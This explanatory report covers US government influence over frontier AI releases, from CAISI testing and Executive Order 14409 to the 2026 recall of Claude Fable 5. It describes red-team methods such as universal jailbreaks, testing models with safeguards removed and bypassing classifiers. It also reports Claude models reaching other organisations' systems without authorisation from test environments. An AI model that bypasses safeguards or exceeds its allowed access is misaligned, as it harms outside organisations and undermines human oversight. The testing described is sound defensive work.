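# How far governments can influence what AI companies build, when they release it and whom they consult

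## What parts of an AI company's plans can a government influence?

A handful of private companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. These companies largely decide for themselves what to build and when to release it, but governments have taken a growing part in those decisions since 2023. American and British officials test some new models before the public can use them, public agencies buy AI systems for their own work, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips.

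Much of this influence began with safety reviews, in which officials wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. But a government that examines a product before launch may also come to affect the launch date, which customers get it first, or the product itself. Its influence depends partly on when it steps in.

### The life of a model

A model starts on a company's product roadmap, its plan for what to build next and in what order. Executives choose how large the model should be, which abilities to favour (such as writing software over conversation) and how many chips to set aside for it. They often have to commit to chips and data centres long before training starts, and they rarely publish these plans.

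Next, engineers train the model. They first have it predict huge amounts of text, which gives it general knowledge. They then reward it for good answers and useful actions, which shapes its behaviour. The company chooses the data, which skills and conduct to reward, and when to stop training.

The company also adds safeguards, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. One common filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. The company decides which tasks count as harmful and how strict to be. A filter strict enough to keep criminals from finding security flaws in software will also hinder people who look for those flaws to fix them.

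Staff usually work with a model before any customer does, to test it and to help with their own code and research. The company decides who has access during this period and whether the model can reach the internet. A model can already cause harm at this stage. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases, which Anthropic itself reported, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Checks that officials tie to a launch do little about such accidents.

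Some models then go through a limited preview, a first release to a small group of customers. The company picks the customers and decides how long the preview lasts. If a model is very good at finding security flaws, a preview can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

General release makes the model available to any paying customer or to the public. The company sets the date, the price and the list of countries. It also chooses whether to keep the model on its own servers or publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing weights is very hard to undo, because anyone with a copy can keep it. A company that doesn't publish them can still tighten a classifier, retrain the model, cut off a group of users or take the model down after release. Anthropic took down Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

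The release decision covers whether, when and to whom a company makes a model available, and with which safeguards. Outsiders can change this decision much more easily than the roadmap. Once a company has paid for months of training, a stricter filter or a two-week delay costs little by comparison, while building a different model means starting again. Officials who first see a model when it is nearly finished are therefore well placed to affect its safeguards and release date, but not the kind of model it is. To influence the roadmap, governments have to act earlier, probably through money, chips or a large order.

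### What a government can offer or withhold

Governments deal with AI companies in six main roles, and each gives officials something different to bargain with.

| Role | What it can offer | What it can withhold or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Early warning of flaws, expert knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, reassurance for customers | Its expertise, or a favourable result |
| Customer | Contracts, and the standing that comes with them | Renewal, or access to public buyers |
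| Regulator | Permission and legal certainty | Permission; fines and recalls |
| Export controller | Licences to supply models or chips abroad | Those licences |
| Funder or part-owner | Grants, loans and capital | The next payment, or its votes as a shareholder |
| Convener of industry | A seat where companies and officials settle common standards | The invitation, or public approval |

Testing seems to be the weakest role, because a tester with no other powers can only report what it finds. Those reports are still valuable to a company that wants to sell to nervous buyers. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this appeal at an awards ceremony in May 2025, where he asked, "Has someone checked out this model?" and then promised that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

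A government has more leverage over an AI company when it is a customer, because it can stop buying. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, that effectively blacklisted the company. About two months later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the finding and adopt new Anthropic models. By then Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The episode suggests that a government's power as a customer weakens when it badly wants the product.

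As a convener, a government has little to withhold, but it can get rivals to accept the same terms on the same day. On September 29, 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Under its terms, as Mascellino sets them out, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

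- monitor the models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- give an independent committee of the board oversight of all this.

These terms cover matters for a company's board, but not which models the company builds or when it launches them. They create no legal duty, though Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

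In Washington, several of these roles are closely connected. The Commerce Department houses both CAISI, the government's main testing centre for commercial AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports. CAISI's test results can also affect sales to the government. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, and NIST, the standards agency within Commerce that runs CAISI, says the purpose is to support AI evaluation during federal procurement.

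### Four degrees of influence

Officials' role shows what they can bargain with, but not how hard they push. It helps to distinguish four degrees of pressure, illustrated with invented examples.

- **Advice** is a recommendation that the company can ignore at no cost. Government testers find that a model explains how to disable a water plant's pumps, and they suggest a stricter filter.
- A **condition** attaches terms to something the company wants. A health ministry offers to buy 50,000 subscriptions if the company keeps patients' records inside the country.
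- A **veto** blocks a step. A regulator refuses to let a company sell a model that gives medical diagnoses, and the company has to decide what to do with it instead.
- **Direction** means ordering a company to do a particular thing. A defence ministry instructs a company to train a model that reads satellite images and to deliver it by March.

The degrees of government influence overlap. Under preclearance, a legal requirement to obtain government permission before release, a regulator can veto any launch. It can also use that veto to set conditions by naming the changes that would win its approval.

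Advice can also work as a condition without anyone saying so. Suppose a company sells $300 million of services a year to federal agencies, and an official asks it to hold back a new model for two weeks, which would cost it $6 million. If the company's executives think refusing would add 3 percentage points to their chance of losing the federal business, the expected loss is $9 million, and they will probably agree to wait. At 1 percentage point, the expected loss is $3 million, so refusing is cheaper than waiting. The official may not have intended a threat, but the executives' decision depends on how they think the rest of the government will react and how much they would lose if they are right. An export licence works in the same way, except that the company may stand to lose an entire foreign market.

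There is some evidence that companies reason like this. In May 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources at leading AI companies, that the companies were cooperating with a new White House effort to oversee models and saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps." The sources also gave a more public-spirited motive, which was to get security tools to defenders sooner. We can't tell from anonymous accounts which motive mattered more, but they are a reason not to treat a company's consent as proof that it would have made the same choice without officials involved. A plan that changed after officials asked, or the treatment of a company that refused, would be better evidence.

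### How American involvement began

The United States government started by bringing companies together. On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden hosted seven of them at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information with governments and one another on managing risks. They also promised to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks.

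The promises AI companies made in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) left them to decide what to build and when to release it. One promise, to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, did concern what to build, but it was too vague to require or exclude any project. The promises about particular models applied only to systems more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded existing products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies knew when they signed that rules might follow, because the White House announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation.

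The order came that October, and the Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with each company on research into how to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

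Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on June 3, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In the statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The mandate published with his remarks made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in those from adversary countries, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology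 abroad. This last task makes it something of an advocate for the companies it tests. The mandate does not give CAISI the power to block a release or set terms for one.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or absent safeguards, which let evaluators examine abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government could take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

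NIST listed "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the 2026 agreements, so the government expected testing to change some products. But NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations had led a company to alter a model or change a launch date, so the total is little guide to the government's influence.

Some officials already wanted the government to have a larger role. In the same week, Axios, citing the New York Times, described White House discussions of a formal federal role in vetting new models. One camp favoured giving the government first access to each model but no power to block its release. Executive Order 14409 later established a voluntary review. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

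On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Presumably for that reason, CAISI has changed its name again and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Apart from the new term, its mandate matches the 2025 text almost word for word.

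Two administrations with very different views of regulation have thus kept much the same arrangement, in which companies volunteer their models and officials examine them. This early access may well give officials different degrees of influence over what a company builds, when it releases its models and whom it consults first. For example, a government could delay a launch for a month and help choose the first users while knowing almost nothing about the model the company plans to train next.

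## What does voluntary government review of a new model involve?

In a voluntary review, a company lets government specialists use a model, usually before release. The specialists look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the company decides what to do about their findings. The fullest public accounts of this work are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on September 12. Both companies had reasons to make the partnership look productive, but the agencies backed their accounts. NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at the two companies.

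### From first access to retesting

A member of the public whose attack on ChatGPT fails can't easily tell whether the model didn't know the answer, refused to give it, or had its reply stopped by a classifier. Government testers need to tell these cases apart, so companies give them much more than the finished product. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also gave testers descriptions of how the safeguards work, records of known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on what the models should refuse. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success.

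OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help in testing its protections against biological misuse. The testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans abusive accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so a successful test attack doesn't prove that a criminal could have done the same, but it does give the company a chance to find the weakness first.

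Some tests measure what a model can do. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year measuring the abilities of OpenAI's models in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Other tests measure whether a model's safeguards hold. In these, testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that gets harmful answers to many different questions. This matters more than a trick that works on one question, because someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen would need help with a long series of steps. With agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, testers also look for ways an outsider could take control.

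The testers pass their findings to the company's engineers as they work. The engineers change the safeguards, and the testers then attack the new version. OpenAI and UK AISI staff met about once a week from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. Neither company described any duty to act on a finding, so the findings count as advice in the sense used earlier.

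### What the 2025 tests changed

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped the team learn how the system was built, and they attacked the released version afterwards. They found two security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. The team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

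UK AISI's work on biological misuse was slower and broader. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of the classifiers. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods and after setting off many warnings, which would probably have led OpenAI to ban a real attacker. OpenAI released GPT-5 with such jailbreaks still possible.

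Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the two agencies tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models. They found a range of ways to disguise harmful requests so that early versions missed them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and used others to improve its detection. The biggest change either company attributed to government testing came in response to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic decided that a patch would fix only one of many similar weaknesses, so it restructured the safeguards instead.

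By the companies' accounts, officials influenced safeguards in 2025, but neither company reported moving a release date or dropping an ability or a whole model because of what the testers found. The UK AISI work on biological safeguards wasn't tied to any one launch, and CAISI seems to have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws when the product was already on sale. A company might prefer not to publicize a delay, so we can't be sure that there was none, but a flaw that engineers can fix in a day gives little reason to postpone a release.

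The public learns about this testing mostly from the companies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements with NIST did not provide for public transparency about tests. Some details should stay private, since a full report on an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. But in June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations altogether, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to continue testing models internally.

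Members of both parties objected or asked for reasons. The Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, released a letter questioning Cairncross about the reported order. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department in August why CAISI had also removed documents about its agreements with companies. In his letter, Khanna quoted one finding that did become public, from a preliminary evaluation in which CAISI and UK AISI judged that the guardrails of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

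### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a second kind of voluntary review, led by intelligence and security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design the review. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

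Section 3(a) concerns which models the government should review. The agencies must develop a classified benchmark to test models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI's testing covers both cyber and biological dangers.

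Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," so a company may not know in advance where the threshold lies. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, concludes that developers of models with strong cyber abilities should expect to have to talk to the government to find out whether the order covers them.

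Under Section 3(b), a company can voluntarily ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the company can also choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners," and to work with the government to select those partners. The stated purposes of this early access are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

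Under the order, the 30 days come before the limited preview, although several news reports described them as a period before public release. If a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on July 1, the government could have it from June 1. The order sets no length for the preview, so the company might run it for two weeks or four months before general release. The total delay could therefore be much longer than 30 days, though a company that had planned a preview anyway would lose less time.

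Section 2(d) deals with the software flaws that such models find. If 20 companies point a powerful model at the same widely used program, they may all report the same flaws to a few maintainers, who must work out which to repair first. The order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. Section 2(c) directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and similar bodies get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore has an interest in getting these models used as well as in checking them.

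Section 3(c) makes the review voluntary in law by stating that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, such as export controls, and adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that felt officials were treating the review as compulsory could point to section 3(c), but it could sue them only under some other law.

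The order does not specify what happens after a bad result. Government testers might find, in the third week of access, that a model can break into the control systems of most water plants, and the company's engineers might need two months to build a reliable safeguard. The order would not require the company to wait or allow the government to keep the model beyond 30 days. It would not even require the testers to tell the company what they found. Officials who wanted a delay would have to persuade the company or use a different power.

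The order also has no procedure for resolving disagreements over partners, and no rule on whether a model needs a new review after the company retrains it. It leaves terms on confidentiality and use to the framework, so it is unclear from the text alone whether an agency could use a model for its own operations during the 30 days. This matters because the government also wants to be a customer for these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

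The Congressional Research Service also said that companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that storing those details could make federal computers a target for thieves. Officials could also learn something from the answers about where a company's research is heading, which they would not learn from ordinary tests of a finished model.

### The draft that Trump withdrew

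Trump had planned to sign a very similar order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he disliked parts of the text and worried that it could weaken America's lead over China.

Press accounts disagreed about what the draft would have required. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release, but also described participation as voluntary. Some officials had also publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI." The FDA must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Readers could easily have concluded that the government was about to make developers wait three months before releasing these models.

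Under the draft order, no company would have had to take part in a review. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text, which a source had leaked. It set out a "voluntary framework" in which developers "would be able to" give the government access for "up to 90 days" before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The draft also contained the clause against mandatory licensing or preclearance, in the same words as the signed order. SiliconANGLE described a version that the White House had circulated two days before the planned signing, so the wording may have changed slightly in between, but neither account supports the idea of a compulsory review.

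In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the texts. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the officials whom the agencies must consult. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day limit. For a company that releases a major model every four months, a 90-day review would take up most of the time between releases, compared with about a quarter for a 30-day review.

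Opponents of the draft order got the review shortened but did not stop the scheme. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, and more than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign it.

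### The framework that the White House kept private

The order left most practical questions to a framework due by August 1. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, and many people outside the companies had expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that officials don't have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

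Most of what we know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on a meeting with companies the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so officials would have a lot of room to decide which models qualify.

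The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and one passage rules out reading the framework as a restriction on these models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. If the aim is to catch dangerous models before release, this is an odd gap, since open models are the ones developers can't withdraw afterwards.

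For the models it covers, the framework provides for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. The framework would also limit employees' access during the 30 days, but Axios didn't specify whose employees. If the limits apply to the company's own staff, they could burden the company by interrupting the internal use that usually comes before a launch.

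Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the tests more realistic but leaves officials little chance to affect the model's basic design. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House also limited the review at the request of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreeing that they could keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results.

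The White House had not released the framework by early November 2026. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Others also wanted it published, including a coalition from the left and right described in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials quickly released 132 pages in response to the lawsuit, but they had blacked out almost everything on them, as the AI researcher Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

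On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over anything from a further search. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the 30 records, which run to 60 pages:

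- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites as the record covering the scheme's legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The framework is thus a short document, and officials were approving early users more than a month before they finished it. One of the stated grounds for withholding it, an exemption for national security secrets, is a little hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. Perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely, or someone classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

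### Can a company refuse?

Some critics consider the word "voluntary" misleading. Protect Democracy's complaint, quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and predicted that open-ended orders would give officials more ways to control AI, perhaps even its content. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans because it was voluntary.

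On the day Trump signed the order, the White House responded to critics in a social media post quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The post described a process for companies to share advanced cyber models voluntarily and added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The White House argued that oversight on that scale would chill free speech and innovation. The scheme does exclude most new models, but the post doesn't address the critics' main concern, which is what would happen to a company that declined to share a covered model.

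The order's text supports the White House's position that review is voluntary. No clause penalises a refusal, and officials don't need special powers to make a request. The government's actions that summer suggest otherwise. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, recalled that the government had used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market, and had then worked closely with OpenAI before a launch in July. The export controls did not come from the order, but executives at other companies could see that the government had a way to stop a release and was willing to use it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

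Protect Democracy's strongest claim is that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). This goes beyond the evidence. The withheld messages suggest that officials approve some of the first users of covered models, which is a significant power but different from approving a general release. The list contains no records of release approvals, but the group hadn't asked for them, so their absence doesn't show that there were none.

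A small developer, or one that publishes its weights, can probably ignore the scheme. Refusing is likely to be much harder for the few companies with closed models near the cyber threshold, especially if they sell to federal agencies or to customers abroad. No company is publicly known to have refused a review and released a covered model anyway, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

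## Can a government delay or withdraw a model?

The US government did both in the summer of 2026. On June 12 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Two weeks later OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's public release at the White House's request. Officials had not yet finished the review framework that Executive Order 14409 called for, so they and the companies worked out the terms as they went along. By autumn there was much less public argument, even though OpenAI had released a model with stronger hacking abilities than GPT-5.6.

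### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that block a wide range of cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

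Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Officials also raised no objection when Anthropic announced the planned release, according to reporting by The Information relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

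The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It told the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

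The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking users by location wouldn't have worked, because the order covered a French engineer in Chicago but not an American on holiday in Paris. Business customers would also have had to check the nationality of their own staff. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

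The order was about foreigners, but it led to a worldwide recall of a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. We don't know whether officials expected this. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to build a nationality check and keep its American customers. The order also barred employees who weren't US citizens from using the model, whereas a rule about launches would normally leave staff free to use it for testing and research.

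### The evidence against Fable 5

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are clearly part of an attack and requests that could help either an attacker or a defender. As what it calls a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets an answer to a request in this margin has bypassed the safeguard, but may have learned nothing they couldn't have learned from other models.

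Anthropic concluded that this had happened in the Amazon case. When it tried the same tasks on weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also match the most serious result in the report.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison models were already available, so others who had the report could repeat the tests. It is harder to tell whether the same method, with more work, could have unlocked the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. Anthropic found no sign of that. But it describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users. An official who took that description seriously could reasonably have worried about even a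 small gap in the safeguards.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, seems to have been less worried. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, the department forced a product off the market over safeguards that its own specialists rated highly, although CAISI may have reached that view only after the order.

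The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way. Others blamed Anthropic's marketing, including Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

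Two weeks later the government also stepped in with OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House. This is some evidence against the punishment theory. A source told Axios that officials had acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an unexplained order on a Friday evening. The feud may therefore have affected how officials intervened, even if it had nothing to do with their decision to intervene.

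Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts, and it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it:

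- took attackers well beyond what existing tools can do;
- worked for many kinds of attack;
- needed little effort or skill to turn into a real attack;
- was easy for other people to find.

The Amazon method would score low on the first test if Anthropic's comparison is right. A shared scale would help officials explain why one flaw justifies a recall and another doesn't. However, the scale would apply to the companies drafting it, so officials would need their own way to check the scores.

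### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior executives to Washington, including its co-founder Tom Brown, who met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns. The company had good reason to settle quickly, because it had just filed confidentially to go public and investors would want to know whether the government could impose such restrictions again.

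On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," a group of US organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off the market. The government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, and officials seem to have cared more about who had the model than about how dangerous it was.

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. The first approved users of Mythos 5 had waited at least 14 days. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign members of Glasswing. Officials therefore still had some influence over who could use Mythos 5, although no order was in force.

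Lutnick attached terms to the decision. According to a letter described in Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could bring back the restrictions if the company broke its promises or if circumstances changed, and the second ground is very broad.

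The most visible change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the method in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. At launch, Fable 5 handed requests to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much the new classifier would raise that share.

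Customers soon complained that the model was more restricted on coding tasks and refused basic questions in biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the dispute. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks. In the meantime, many programmers got a less useful product because of a method that, by the company's analysis, gave attackers nothing new. If the analysis is right, the change did very little to improve safety directly, though it may have got Fable 5 back on sale.

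Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Officials get more access to important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests.
- **Information.** Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and lets them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- **Research.** New teams at Anthropic work on priorities it shares with the government, and the company sets aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
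- **Common standards.** Anthropic helps officials and other developers agree on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

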